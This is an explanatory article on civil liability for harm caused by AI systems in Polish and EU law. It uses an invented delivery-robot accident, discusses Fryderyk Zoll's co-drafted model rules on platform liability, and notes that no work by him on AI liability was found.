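# Fryderyk Zoll on civil liability for harm caused by AI systems

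## Who is Fryderyk Zoll, and what has he written on liability for AI?

The law of civil liability for AI determines who must compensate a person when an AI system injures them or damages their property. The hardest cases arise between strangers. An injured passer-by, unlike a customer, has no contract to rely on and depends on tort liability, the duty to compensate for damage even where there is no contract with the victim. Ziemianin noted in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence* (2021) that most tort rules are older than the technology, and lawyers in Poland and elsewhere in Europe disagree about how well those rules fit AI.

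Fryderyk Zoll, born in 1970, is a professor of civil law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He studied there and at Heidelberg and Vienna, and he holds an honorary doctorate from a university in Ternopil, Ukraine, according to Copernicus Festival's *Fryderyk Zoll*. SAKIG's *Fryderyk Zoll*, an undated profile on a Polish arbitration court's website, lists his fields as civil law and contracts, banking law, administrative law and European law. He held a Fulbright fellowship at the Catholic University of America in 2003–04, taught as a visiting professor in Kiel and Mainz, and co-wrote a 2005 book chapter on arbitration in Poland. He has also helped draft European model rules (non-binding draft laws that scholars write for lawmakers to use), including rules on the liability of online platforms.

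A limited search in Polish, English, German and Ukrainian found no text or talk by Zoll on liability for AI. It did not cover the Jagiellonian repository or the journal *Transformacje Prawa Prywatnego*. There is therefore no basis for attributing to him a view on whether such liability should depend on fault, who should have to prove what, or which business should pay.

His name appears in the Polish literature on AI, but it can refer to an earlier author. *Civil liability for damage caused by the operation of artificial intelligence* (Kaniewski and Kowacz, 2025) reviews what Polish civil lawyers had written on the subject. One of its 24 references is by a Fryderyk Zoll, but that work, *Zobowiązania w zarysie* ("Obligations in Outline"), was published in Warsaw in 1948, 22 years before the living Zoll was born. The absence of anything by the living Zoll is weak evidence that he has not published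 a well-known piece on AI liability, since scholars cite only what they need for an article.

Zoll's great-grandfather, Fryderyk Zoll the younger (1865–1948), wrote the textbook *Zobowiązania w zarysie*. He held the chair of civil law in Kraków from 1897 until his death and drafted much of the Polish legislation of the 1920s on copyright, patents and unfair competition. Pol (2005), in *Fryderyk Zoll (młodszy) (1865–1948)*, quotes from his preface to the textbook, which confirms that he wrote it. The book explains the Polish Code of Obligations of 1933, which the present Civil Code has replaced. Authors may still cite it on general questions about obligations, but it can hardly discuss software.

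The younger Zoll's father, Fryderyk Zoll the elder (1834–1917), was also a jurist. He taught Roman law in Kraków for 44 years and wrote *Pandekta*, a multi-volume textbook that Sondel, in *Fryderyk Zoll (starszy) (1834-1917)*, describes as still irreplaceable. Copernicus Festival's *Andrzej Zoll* and Pol's article together show that Andrzej Zoll, a criminal lawyer who presided over Poland's constitutional court from 1993 to 1997, is the younger Zoll's grandson and the living professor's father. A library search may also bring up a contemporary, Fryderyk S. Zoll, whom University of Münster's *Fryderyk S. Zoll* lists as a doctoral candidate working on law and literature.

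### The delivery robot

The law is easiest to explain with an invented case. A courier firm in Kraków uses a small wheeled robot to carry parcels along the pavement. Another company wrote the software that steers it. The robot swerves without warning, runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. A camera across the street records the collision. Engineers find nothing wrong with the robot's wheels, brakes or sensors. The log contains the command to turn left but no explanation for it, and nobody can say why the robot swerved.

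The courier firm is the operator because it controls how the robot is run and earns money from it. The software company is a producer, a business that makes a product (software included) or has it made under its own name. The customer waiting for the parcel is a user, someone who uses an AI system without controlling how it is run. The robot has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued, and it owns nothing with which to pay damages. The pedestrian has to find a person or a company to sue, and she has no contract with any of them.

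Her trouble comes from opacity, which makes it difficult to find out why an AI system produced a given output. Wilmer, in *KI-Haftungsfragen*, a set of German lecture slides, lists several possible causes of a wrong decision: the training data, the programming, changes the system made to its own program, or something it learned wrongly from experience. Any of these could have caused the swerve, and a different person may be responsible for each. Bad training data, for example, may be the fault of a data supplier whom the pedestrian has never heard of. Wilmer also mentions a lack of reproducibility. Even if engineers run the robot past a volunteer fifty times on the same pavement at the same hour and it never swerves, they learn little about the accident, because the light, the passers-by and perhaps the software have changed since.

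### What she must prove if liability depends on fault

Fault-based liability arises only if the defendant acted wrongly, either intentionally or carelessly. Nobody suggests intent here, so the pedestrian must show that she suffered damage, that the courier firm or the software company was careless, and that this carelessness caused the damage.

She can easily prove the damage, since she has the hospital records and the bill. Carelessness is harder to prove, but not impossible. Perhaps the courier firm kept using the robot after complaints about sudden turns, or put off installing an update. Perhaps the software company never tested the program on a crowded pavement. The evidence for any of this is in the two businesses' files, and she would need a way to get it.

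Even if she gets access to it and proves that the courier firm installed an update three weeks late, she must also show that the robot would have driven straight on with the update in place. For that she needs to know why it turned, so the software's opacity hurts her claim most at this step. A court can often judge whether a firm was careless without understanding the software, by looking at what the firm knew and what a sensible firm would have done, but it is harder for the court to connect the carelessness to the accident.

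When a judge cannot establish a fact, the burden of proof determines who loses. In an ordinary fault claim the victim bears that burden, so the pedestrian loses even though everyone agrees that the robot hit her and that she did nothing wrong.

The result can be odd when there are two defendants. Say that the judge, having heard all the evidence, puts the chance that the courier firm's carelessness caused the swerve at 40%, the chance that the software company's did at 40%, and the chance that nobody was careless at 20%. It is then 80% likely that one of the two businesses carelessly broke her wrist. But even if the law asked her only to show that her version was more likely than not, she would fail against the courier firm at 40% and fail against the software company at 40%. Unless some special rule treats the two together, she goes home with nothing. (Courts do not work with such exact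 figures, but the difficulty does not depend on them.)

Opinions differ on what has gone wrong here. According to the publisher's summary of Beckers and Teubner's *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, a German book on liability for AI, nobody is liable under current law if the people involved acted carefully. That is a fair description of fault-based liability, but it is too broad for the law as a whole, which also includes strict liability. Beckers and Teubner want to fill the gap with new forms of liability. One, for autonomous software agents, is modelled on a principal's liability for an agent. The courier firm would then answer for the robot's swerve roughly as an employer answers for a clumsy messenger, and the pedestrian could point to the robot's conduct without having to find a careless human.

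Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to the starting point, arguing that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" distort the assessment of existing law and that the main challenge is causation spread over the conduct of many people. The 40–40–20 example fits this diagnosis well, because two groups of humans made decisions, either could have caused the accident, and the victim cannot tell which. The remaining 20% fits Beckers and Teubner. If everyone took care and the robot still swerved, a court will not find a careless defendant, however well it sorts out the human contributions. How much of the problem each side has described depends on how often such accidents happen, which is a question of fact about machines and the firms that run them.

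### What she must prove if liability is strict

Strict liability, which Polish law calls liability on the principle of risk, is liability without fault. If a statute makes the operator of a delivery robot strictly liable for injuries the robot causes, the pedestrian has to prove her damage, that the courier firm was the operator, and that the running of the robot caused the damage, but she does not have to explain why the robot swerved. She can prove the damage with the hospital records, the firm's role probably with its name on the side of the robot, and the cause with the street camera footage.

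Strict liability still requires causation, but the pedestrian only has to trace her injury to the robot, whereas the fault rule required her to trace it further back to a human mistake. The operator does not always have to pay. Strict liability rules usually allow a few exceptions, for instance where the victim alone was to blame or where an overwhelming outside event caused the accident, and the courier firm must prove that one applies. If it suspects that a stranger kicked the robot into her path but cannot prove it, the firm loses, whereas under the fault rule the same lack of evidence defeated the pedestrian's claim.

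Whether this is fair to the courier firm is debatable, because the firm pays even if it did everything a careful operator could do. The usual defence is that the firm put the robot on the pavement for its own profit, can insure against accidents and can spread the premium over thousands of deliveries, while the pedestrian whose wrist was broken gained nothing from the robot. The usual reply is that a small firm facing such costs may give up robots even where they are safer than the vans they replace. Both arguments could also have been made about steam engines, so they have little to do with AI in particular.

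A legislature that opts for strict liability must also choose who bears it. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends placing it on the party best able to control and manage the risk. In the robot's case, it is not obvious who that is. The courier firm chooses the streets, hours and speed, and can take the robot out of service tonight. The software company can correct the steering of every robot that runs its program, which the courier firm cannot do. The software company looks like the better target if the aim is to reduce swerves, and the courier firm does if the aim is for the pedestrian to know at once whom to sue.

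A producer's liability usually depends on a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. The victim need not prove that the software company was careless, so lawyers commonly call this strict liability. She must still prove the defect and that it caused her injury, which brings back some of the old difficulty. She may argue that a pavement robot that turns and hits a pedestrian for no visible reason is plainly less safe than people may expect. The software company may answer that its program was sound and that the courier firm had set it up badly. Poland is now changing its rules on this point. Rzeczpospolita's *Oprogramowanie stanie się w polskim prawie takim samym produktem, jak samochód* (2026) covers a draft amendment to the Civil Code that would let consumers claim for harm from unsafe software and updates.

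Lawmakers can also keep fault as the basis of liability but shift the burden of proof to the defendant. The pedestrian would show that the robot hit her, and the courier firm would then have to show that it had taken proper care or that its carelessness did not cause the harm. This helps her a good deal if the firm kept poor records or has something to hide, but not if it can document that it took care throughout. In that case, only strict liability would get her compensated.

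If the courier firm pays the pedestrian, either because it is strictly liable or because it would rather settle, it will want the money back from the software company. Unlike the pedestrian, the firm has a contract with that company, which may include a clause about accidents. Without such a clause, the firm may have to prove that the software was to blame, even though it doesn't know why the robot swerved either.

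## How do the platform rules that Zoll co-drafted divide liability?

Zoll has also written about liability on online platforms, such as marketplaces and booking sites. When a tradesman found through a platform does a bad job, the customer may want to claim from the platform as well as the tradesman. The rules Zoll helped draft determine when that is possible.

The platform rules began as a proposal for an EU directive, which a group of European academics wrote in 2015 and 2016. In 2016, the council of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body that drafts proposals for European law, decided to take over the project, and the new team first met in Kraków in January 2017. Jagiellonian University Press later published a commentary on the proposal, *Discussion Draft of a Directive on Online Intermediary Platforms* (2019), edited by Christoph Busch, Gerhard Dannemann, Hans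 Schulte-Nölke, Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska and Zoll. ELI's *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019) lists Zoll, under the University of Osnabrück, as one of five Reporters, who chaired the discussions and wrote up the results. ELI's council and members approved the rules in early 2020, according to ELI's brochure *ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2020).

The Reporters' preface describes the text as a common effort, so no single article in it shows what Zoll himself thinks. His commentary in *Article 16* is better evidence, because there he explains the liability chapter of the 2016 draft under his own name and criticises parts of it.

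Zoll starts from the ordinary rule that a contract binds only the people who made it. A platform has one contract with the customer and another with the supplier, and the customer and supplier have a third for the sale or service. A platform that clearly presents itself as an intermediary is therefore not liable, in principle, when the supplier fails to perform. But Zoll thinks this often misdescribes what platforms do. A platform may organise the market, collect the money and dominate everyone's dealings, so that it looks much like a trader who does business with the help of suppliers. He would keep the suppliers liable too, since they usually have more freedom than employees. Under certain conditions, he argues, platform and supplier should form one "camp" and share the contractual risks as well as the profits.

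### The platform's own statements and promises

Suppose a platform for booking electricians in Kraków states on its home page that every electrician it lists holds a valid licence, but one does not. Under Article 22 of the Model Rules, the platform is liable for the damage its misleading statement causes to customers or suppliers. If it also promises a refund whenever an electrician fails to turn up, it must honour that guarantee under Article 23, whether the customer is a consumer or a business.

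The 2016 draft listed both cases as exceptions to the principle that a platform is not liable for its suppliers. Zoll objects that they are not exceptions, because in both cases the platform is liable for its own statements.

### Warnings that the platform ignores

If the electrician writes the false claim about a licence on his own profile, the platform is in a better position, because it has no general duty to check what suppliers publish. Once somebody reports the claim, the platform must take reasonable steps under Article 9 to have it corrected or removed, and to tell customers who have already booked and may have relied on it. A platform that does nothing is liable under Article 24 for the resulting damage to its users.

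Article 8 deals with more serious dangers. Suppose two customers send the platform photographs of live wires that an electrician left exposed, the platform lets him go on taking bookings, and the next customer gets a shock. The platform had credible evidence of conduct likely to cause physical injury and took no adequate measures, so it must pay for the harm that its inaction caused. It must also pay if the shock injures the customer's lodger, who has no contract with anyone, because Article 8 also protects people exposed to the risks of the service. The European Law Institute's comments limit this extension to people who fall within the protection of a user's contract with the platform, or who are so closely and directly affected that the harm was foreseeable.

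This resembles fault-based liability, since the platform is liable because it knew of a danger and did too little. The drafters adapted the idea from the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the directive shielded platforms that did not know of illegal content but gave no positive basis for holding the others liable. Articles 8 and 9 of the platform rules provide that basis by making knowledge a ground for liability.

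Under the 2016 draft, a platform that relied on customer reviews to correct a supplier's false information bore the burden of proving that the reviews had done so. The later Model Rules contain no such provision, so they are somewhat more favorable to platforms on this point.

### Liability alongside the supplier

The cases so far involve something the platform itself did or failed to do. The platform can also be liable for the electrician's bad work, in two ways.

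One is a failure to make clear who the customer is contracting with. Article 13 requires the platform to tell customers prominently, as early as possible and again just before they book, that their contract will be with the electrician. If it doesn't, Article 19 gives them the same rights against the platform as they have against him. The 2016 draft had left such platforms partly to national law. Zoll thought this unworkable because "transparent" is a vague word and customers would never know which rules applied. He proposed making the platform jointly liable with the supplier throughout the EU, without requiring the customer to try the supplier first. The group discussed the idea in Osnabrück in March 2017 but did not reach a decision. Article 19 is close to his proposal, though the published documents do not show whose argument prevailed.

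The other route is open to customers even if the platform has been perfectly frank about its role. Under Article 20 they have the same rights against the platform if they can "reasonably rely" on its having a predominant influence over the supplier. Article 20 names seven criteria that a court may consider. Suppose that the electricians' platform operates as follows:

| Criterion | The electricians' platform |
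|---|---|
| Customer and supplier can conclude their contract only through the platform | Met: customers book in the app |
| The platform withholds the supplier's identity or contact details until the contract exists | Met: the name appears after booking |
| The only way to pay lets the platform hold back the supplier's money | Met: it keeps the money until three days after the job |
| The platform essentially determines the contract terms | Met: every electrician uses its standard terms |
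| The platform sets the price | Met: it fixes an hourly rate |
| Marketing centres on the platform and not on the suppliers | Met: advertisements show only its logo |
| The platform promises to monitor suppliers and enforce standards beyond what the law requires | Not met: it only publishes reviews |

A customer pays 800 złoty for new wiring in her kitchen, and half the sockets are dead. With six of the seven criteria met, a court would very probably find that the platform has predominant influence over the electrician, although the European Law Institute warns in its comments against applying the list mechanically. If the law entitles her to a price reduction of 300 złoty from the electrician, she can then claim it from the platform, however carefully the platform chose him. The platform could not exclude this liability in its terms, because Article 26 forbids departures from the rules to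 the user's detriment.

The platform can then recover the 300 złoty from the electrician under Article 25. If he is bankrupt, the platform bears the loss, whereas under the ordinary rule the customer would have borne it. If he is a hobbyist who does odd jobs at weekends, consumer law does not apply between him and the customer, but under Article 21 she still has a consumer's rights against the platform, as if he were a business.

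Zoll had suggested in his chapter that the platform should be able to raise the supplier's defences, such as an expired time limit, unless the platform was mostly responsible for the failure, for example because it never passed on the order. The Model Rules have no express provision on this.

### Objections to the predominant-influence test

The outcome of the test is hard to predict for some platforms. A court would have little trouble with the electricians' platform, or with a noticeboard site where tradesmen post their own prices and telephone numbers. A harder case is a marketplace where customers must order and pay in the app, but sellers appear by name and set their own prices and terms. It meets two criteria, perhaps three, and Article 20 gives neither weights nor a threshold. The drafters accepted this uncertainty and left the decision to the court in each case. Giving courts some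 freedom makes sense because a platform could easily design its way around a fixed threshold, for instance by letting suppliers rewrite a clause or two. But the operator of such a marketplace still cannot tell what to insure against.

A second difficulty is why liability should depend on the customer's impression of the platform if a court can look at the facts. Filatova-Bilous (2021), in *Once again platform liability*, contrasts the drafters' test, which considers the relationship from the customer's point of view, with an objective test from two cases before the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the Court treated Uber as providing a transport service, and in 2019 it treated Airbnb as a mere intermediary. According to the Court's Advocate General in the Airbnb case, the most important factor was whether the platform had a decisive influence on the conditions of the service.

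Filatova-Bilous replies that both disputes concerned public regulation, and that for broken contracts the customer's perception is the more relevant standard. She relies on the *Wathelet* case of 2016, in which a woman bought a used car from a garage that was selling it for a private owner. The Court held that an intermediary can be liable as the seller if it leads the consumer to believe that it owns the goods. For injuries from defective products, however, she prefers the objective test. In practice the two tests may differ less than this suggests, because price, terms and payment are facts about how the platform runs its business and would also be the basis for a customer's reasonable reliance.

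*Wathelet* supports this argument only in part. Ms Wathelet was mistaken about who was selling the car, while the customer in the kitchen knows that her contract is with the electrician. She may well believe that the platform controls him without believing that it will pay for his mistakes. A Portuguese dissertation, *Os contratos celebrados através de mercados em linha*, addresses this difference with a test under which the platform is liable if its conduct justifiably convinces the customer that it will bear the consequences when something goes wrong. That test fits ordinary contract law better, but it would be easier to escape, since a platform could announce on every page that it accepts no responsibility for suppliers. Zoll points out that EU travel law already limits the effect of such labels, because under the Package Travel Directive a trader cannot avoid liability merely by calling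 itself an intermediary.

Platforms that must stand behind thousands of suppliers may also raise their fees to cover the cost, turn away newcomers or never start up. Spier and Van Loo (2025), writing about American law, dispute the assumptions that liability inevitably has such effects and that market pressure alone makes platforms police bad actors. They are criticising the broad immunity of US platforms, so their argument only partly applies to Article 20. The platform's right to recover from the supplier addresses this cost more directly, but its value depends on the details. Portugal has enacted a version of the test, and Morais Carvalho, in *Portugal*, notes that a platform there must apparently prove that the goods were already faulty on delivery, without the presumption that helps consumers in the first two years. A platform can therefore be liable to the customer and still fail to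 recover from the seller for the same defect.

The seventh criterion may also discourage platforms from promising to supervise their suppliers, since such a promise strengthens the case against the platform. The drafters reduced this risk after 2016 by counting only promises that go beyond what the law requires, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the electricians' platform to promise less.

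### Later legislation

The Portuguese statute, Decree-Law 84/2021, shows the influence of these rules most clearly. Two EU directives of 2019, on consumer sales and on digital content, had left member states free to extend liability to platforms. Morais Carvalho describes the Portuguese scheme as strongly influenced by ELI's. Article 44 makes a marketplace jointly liable for non-conforming goods or digital services if it has a predominant influence on the conclusion of the contract. It lists four situations that count as such influence and joins them with "or", so a single one seems to be enough. This makes the test more predictable, but it also covers marketplaces that meet only two or three of ELI's criteria.

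In an October 2020 resolution, the European Parliament asked for something similar at EU level. It wanted the planned Digital Services Act to address marketplaces with predominant influence over suppliers, where no manufacturer, importer or distributor in the EU could be held liable. *Platform Regulation Beyond the DSA* (Busch, 2021) compares this resolution with Article 20. The act that followed in 2022 is more modest. It keeps the liability exemption for platforms that only host other people's information. Busch (2023) explains that the Court of Justice had already denied this exemption to platforms whose active role gives them knowledge or control. Under Article 6(3) of the act, a marketplace also loses the exemption from consumer-law liability if an average consumer would believe that the product is provided by the platform or by a supplier under its authority or control. This condition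 is close to "reasonably rely", but meeting it only removes a defence, and the customer must still find a rule that makes the platform liable. The new Product Liability Directive uses the same condition for defective products.

All these rules concern contracts made through platforms, and the Model Rules do not regulate AI. Their reasoning could be extended to AI, though this is not Zoll's view: a business that sells an AI service under its own brand, at its own price and on its own terms might have to answer to its customers for the failures of the company that supplies the software. A customer would then not need to find out which company made the mistake. The pedestrian with the broken wrist would gain almost nothing, because she has no contract. Only the reasoning behind Article 8 might help her, if the courier firm took its orders through a platform that already had credible evidence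 of the firm's robots swerving into people.

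## Can Polish tort law compensate harm caused by AI?

The pedestrian whose wrist the delivery robot broke has a fair chance of compensation in Poland, although the Civil Code of 1964 contains no rules on AI. Lerman-Balsaux, Pfeifer-Chomiczewska and Staszczyk (2025), in *Rapport polonais*, a report for the Association Henri Capitant, a society of civil-law jurists, knew of no specific example from the Polish courts either. Her lawyer would have to choose among provisions on carelessness, power stations, cars and unsafe goods. Fault is the general basis of liability. Strict liability applies only where a statute imposes it, so much depends on whether the courier firm or the robot fits one of the statutory descriptions.

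### Fault: Article 415

Under Article 415, anyone who causes damage by their own fault must repair it. In Polish law, a person is at fault if their conduct was unlawful and they acted intentionally or negligently. Unlawful conduct includes breaches of generally accepted rules of conduct as well as of statutes. Article 355 requires more care from a business than from an amateur, which helps the pedestrian. But the courier firm and the software company are both legal persons, and under Article 416 a legal person is liable for its own fault only if one of its organs, such as the management board, was at fault.

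If the courier firm's board put off all software updates until after the Christmas rush, that would look like fault. Kaniewski and Kowacz (2024), in *Odpowiedzialność cywilna za szkody spowodowane funkcjonowaniem sztucznej inteligencji*, report the civil lawyer Monika Wałachowska's suggestion that courts could speak of "organisational fault" where a firm fails to service its devices or ignores the software maker's advice to install fixes.

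Polish courts developed this idea for hospitals. *Tortious Liability Regime for Medical Devices Using Artificial Intelligence* (Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt, 2024) describes a 2013 judgment of the Gdańsk Court of Appeal. A doctor relying on prenatal tests had stimulated a natural birth when a Caesarean section would have been right, and the child suffered a partial disability. The court found that the doctor had acted correctly on the available data and held only the hospital liable, for allowing the use of faulty ultrasound equipment. A hospital that keeps using a diagnostic program with a record of wrong answers could be held liable on the same grounds.

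The case is harder when a machine worked well until the day of the accident. Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt discuss a 2019 article by Leszek Bosek on fault, as does the French-language report. Bosek would find fault only in someone who knew of the danger revealed when the robot corrected its own algorithm, or who should have known of it and had a duty to prevent it. He sees no general duty to keep re-examining a certified robot, since its user rarely has the source code or the expertise. If the courier firm and the software company both met the applicable standards, the swerve is a mere accident under Article 415.

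The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists duties for businesses that supply or use AI systems. Breaching one could well count as unlawful conduct, but Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues doubt that this will be simple to establish. A civil court can build on a supervisory authority's finding of a breach. Without one, it is unclear whether the court may establish the breach itself, and the court may lack access to the technical documentation it would need.

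### Proof and causation: Articles 6 and 361

Article 6 requires the person who derives legal consequences from a fact to prove it, so in a claim under Article 415 the burden of proof is on the pedestrian. Article 361 limits liability to the normal consequences of the defendant's conduct, a rule lawyers call adequate causation. The court asks whether the damage would have happened without the conduct, and then whether conduct of that kind ordinarily makes such damage more likely.

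A board that postpones a correction for sudden turns makes them more likely, so a collision is a normal consequence of the delay. Opacity mainly makes it hard to show that the correction would have prevented this particular swerve. Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt consider it almost impossible in practice to prove causation against the manufacturer of an AI product.

That may be too pessimistic, because Polish judges can use factual presumptions. Article 231 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to treat a fact as established if it follows from other established facts. If the software company's release notes describe the missing update as a fix for unintended left turns, two shopkeepers saw the same robot veer left a week earlier, and none of the firm's updated robots has done so since, a judge could infer that the missing update caused the accident. Polish courts have long reasoned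 like this in medical cases, where they accept a high probability instead of certainty. The burden of proof stays with the pedestrian, however, and the firm can defeat the inference by making another cause equally plausible. If her only evidence is the unexplained swerve, a judge can infer very little about anyone's carelessness.

She can also ask the court to order the firm to produce its documents. Kaniewski and Kowacz point out that Article 248 of the same code already permits this, and under Article 233 the judge decides how much weight to give a party's refusal as evidence. They complain that courts too often fail to use these powers. They also mention printed AI decision trees of well over ten thousand pages, which would not help a judge. And if a firm hands over a complete but uninformative log, it has not refused, so the judge cannot count a refusal against it.

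The Code also does not help a victim who cannot tell which of two businesses was careless. Article 441 makes several wrongdoers jointly liable for the same damage, but the court must first establish that each is responsible, so the pedestrian in the 40–40–20 example still loses.

EU member states still have different rules on fault claims involving AI after the European Commission withdrew its proposal on such claims. Kubera (2026) criticises this lack of harmonisation in *Odpowiedzialność za szkody wynikające z działania systemów sztucznej inteligencji*. The same evidence may now be enough to support a claim in one member state but not in another.

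### The firm's employees: Article 430

Under Article 430, a business is liable for damage that a subordinate causes by fault while carrying out a task for it, even if it chose and supervised the subordinate carefully. If an employee who watches the robots on a screen ignored a warning, the pedestrian can sue the courier firm without proving that its board was at fault. In hospital cases the courts go further and accept "anonymous fault", where the patient must show that someone on the staff was obviously careless but need not show who. Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt think this relaxation does not extend beyond health care.

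A human must still be at fault. If a courier on foot had carelessly knocked the pedestrian over, the firm would have to pay. A robot cannot be a subordinate or be at fault, so a firm that replaces its couriers with robots may also avoid this liability. Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues would consider closing this gap by extending strict liability for helpers to AI tools that do a human helper's work, which is close to what Beckers and Teubner propose for software agents.

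### An enterprise driven by natural forces: Article 435

Article 435 is the most promising provision for the pedestrian. It makes anyone who runs, on their own account, an enterprise set in motion by natural forces (such as steam, gas, electricity or liquid fuel) strictly liable for the damage its operation causes to people or property. The pedestrian would have to prove her injury and its link with the firm's operations. The firm would avoid liability only by proving that the cause was force majeure or the exclusive fault of either the victim or a third party for whom the firm is not responsible.

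Almost every business now uses electricity, so the courts read the provision narrowly and require that the enterprise as a whole depend on natural forces. According to Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt, it also matters whether converting energy into work creates more than average danger, whether the technology is unusually complex, and whether the enterprise needs that level of technology for its purpose. Power companies, gasworks and airports qualify, but the prevailing view is that hospitals do not, even if they own many machines.

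A courier firm that has forty cyclists and is trying out one robot would fail this test. A firm that makes all its deliveries by electric robot has a good chance of passing because it could not function without the robots, though a court might doubt that machines moving at walking pace are more dangerous than average.

Kaniewski and Kowacz agree with Arkadiusz Michalak that the software inside a robot makes no difference under Article 435, because electricity still drives the robot and the robot still does the work. Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues infer from the case law that neither suppliers nor users of AI would fall under the article. That is convincing for a business that exists only on servers, but it seems too broad for a fleet of physical machines, which would be covered if humans steered them by remote control.

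A software company is much harder to bring within the provision. On the traditional reading, a firm that sells code is not set in motion by natural forces merely because its computers run on electricity. Michalak suggests treating "natural force" as a legal rather than a physical concept, so that it could include software. Kaniewski and Kowacz think some such extension is inevitable for AI, and would consider how autonomous the system is and how much harm it could do. An online shop that keeps its customer records in a program would remain outside the provision. But a software company reading the words "steam, gas, electricity" has little reason to think it needs insurance against strict liability.

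Where Article 435 does apply, the courier firm can shift the blame to the software company only by proving that the software company alone was at fault, and the AI's opacity makes this hard to prove.

### The holder of a vehicle: Article 436

Article 436 imposes the same strict liability, with the same defences, on the holder of a mechanically powered means of transport. The nature of the enterprise is irrelevant, so even the firm with forty cyclists could be liable for its one robot. If the firm leases the robot, it is liable in place of the leasing company.

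A self-driving car clearly qualifies as a means of transport. According to Kaniewski and Kowacz, the device must have its own engine, be able to move from place to place, and serve the purpose of transport. Most scholars say drones fail the last condition because they are specialised machines. Widło (2024), in *Tortious Liability for Using Artificial Intelligence*, shows that drone operators are still strictly liable, because the Aviation Law of 2002 applies the Civil Code's vehicle rules to aircraft. No comparable statute covers pavement robots. But a robot that only carries parcels is easier to call a means of transport than a drone that takes photographs, so a court could decide either way on the robot.

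The pedestrian would be better off under this article than some other victims. When two motor vehicles collide, Article 436 makes their holders liable to each other only under the rules on fault. If the robot counts as a vehicle, a motor scooter rider who collided with it would therefore have to prove carelessness.

Kaniewski and Kowacz accept that the holder of a fully autonomous car is liable today, but they consider this wrong. They argue that the holder is a passive passenger whose inaction has no adequate causal link with the accident. This argument would be mistaken as a reading of the present law, since Article 436 requires a link between the vehicle's movement and the damage, not between the holder's conduct and the damage. It is stronger as a case for reform, particularly if autonomous cars prove safer than human drivers and the danger that justified strict liability shrinks. It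 hardly helps a courier firm, which is not a passive passenger and sends the robot out to earn money.

### Dangerous products: Articles 449¹ onwards

The Code's existing product rules, which implement the 1985 EU directive, make a producer strictly liable for damage caused by a defective product. The Code calls such a product "dangerous", and its safety is judged by its normal use. Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt regard these rules as the best basis for claims over AI medical devices, because liability falls on the producer and the patient does not have to prove fault.

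The rules cover only movable things, animals and electricity. Some Polish scholars exclude software even when it is stored on a physical medium. Others accept it as part of a thing, and a third group accepts mass-market programs but not those written for a single client. Kaniewski and Kowacz include AI that is closely integrated with an object, but exclude stand-alone programs and online services. They argue that the legislature would not have needed to add electricity if "movable thing" covered intangibles. A cloud program that misses a tumour on a scan therefore falls outside the rules, even though EU law may class it as a medical device. Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt call this a loophole.

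The delivery robot is a movable thing, but the pedestrian's claim depends on how the courier firm acquired it. If a manufacturer sold the robot with the steering software installed, she can sue that manufacturer, even though the wheels, brakes and sensors were sound, because it marketed the whole robot. If the courier firm bought a bare robot and licensed the software separately, the manufacturer's hardware was safe, and the software alone does not count as a "product". The courier firm combined the two but has a defence because it never placed the result on the market, so the pedestrian may have nobody to sue under these rules.

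She must also show that the robot was dangerous. As Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt report, Księżak relies on a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The Court held that if a series of products has a potential defect, a claimant need not prove the defect in the individual device. Księżak concludes that the unpredictability of autonomous AI can make a product potentially dangerous. But the 2015 case involved devices on which patients' lives depend, and a court may hesitate to apply it to a parcel robot unless other robots of the same series have swerved too. Bosek suggests that autonomy may be part of a robot's normal use if the producer has announced it, which suits a buyer better than a passer-by who has not read the announcement.

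Widło lists the producer's defences under Article 449³. The producer is not liable if it did not put the product into circulation, or did so outside its business. It is also not liable if the danger arose later from a cause that was not already in the product, if the science of the time could not have revealed it, or if it resulted from legal requirements. Software that learns complicates the defence for dangers that arise later. If the robot learned to swerve from months in Kraków traffic, the manufacturer will argue that the danger arose after the sale. The pedestrian could reply, following Deptalski and Dziewałtowski-Gintowt, who would place the defect in the product's capacity for unpredictable learning, that the defect existed from the start.

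The rules cover damage only to property meant and mainly used for personal purposes, and only above a threshold of 500 euros. If the robot wrecked a shopkeeper's window display, the shopkeeper would need another legal basis for a claim. The new Product Liability Directive removes the doubt about software, but Kubera expects defects to remain difficult to prove as products become more complex.

### Can the courts fill the gaps?

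Polish authors disagree about how much of this the courts can repair without new legislation. Kaniewski and Kowacz deny that Polish law can have a true liability gap, because civil courts fill gaps by analogy. They start from the idea that a tort need not be a human act, citing the younger Zoll's textbook, and find a possible model in Article 431, on animals. A robot, like a dog, learns and acts by itself under human supervision. An animal's keeper is liable unless neither the keeper nor anyone the keeper is responsible for was at fault, so by analogy the courier firm would have to prove that it had supervised the robot properly. Even if it did, the court could still award full or partial compensation under Article 431 on grounds of fairness, especially after comparing the two sides' means.

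This would help the pedestrian a great deal, but it fits poorly with the structure of the Code. Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues explain that strict liability and liability in fairness apply only where statute provides for them. If so, a court that extends them by analogy turns exceptions into a general rule. Kaniewski and Kowacz are also not quite consistent, since they refuse to stretch "movable thing" to cover software but would stretch "natural forces" and perhaps "animal". Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues reject the view, which they attribute to a 2023 book edited by Piotr Machnikowski, that existing tort law is conceptually ready for AI. They cite problems of proof, purely financial losses, and the lack of any strict liability rule designed for AI.

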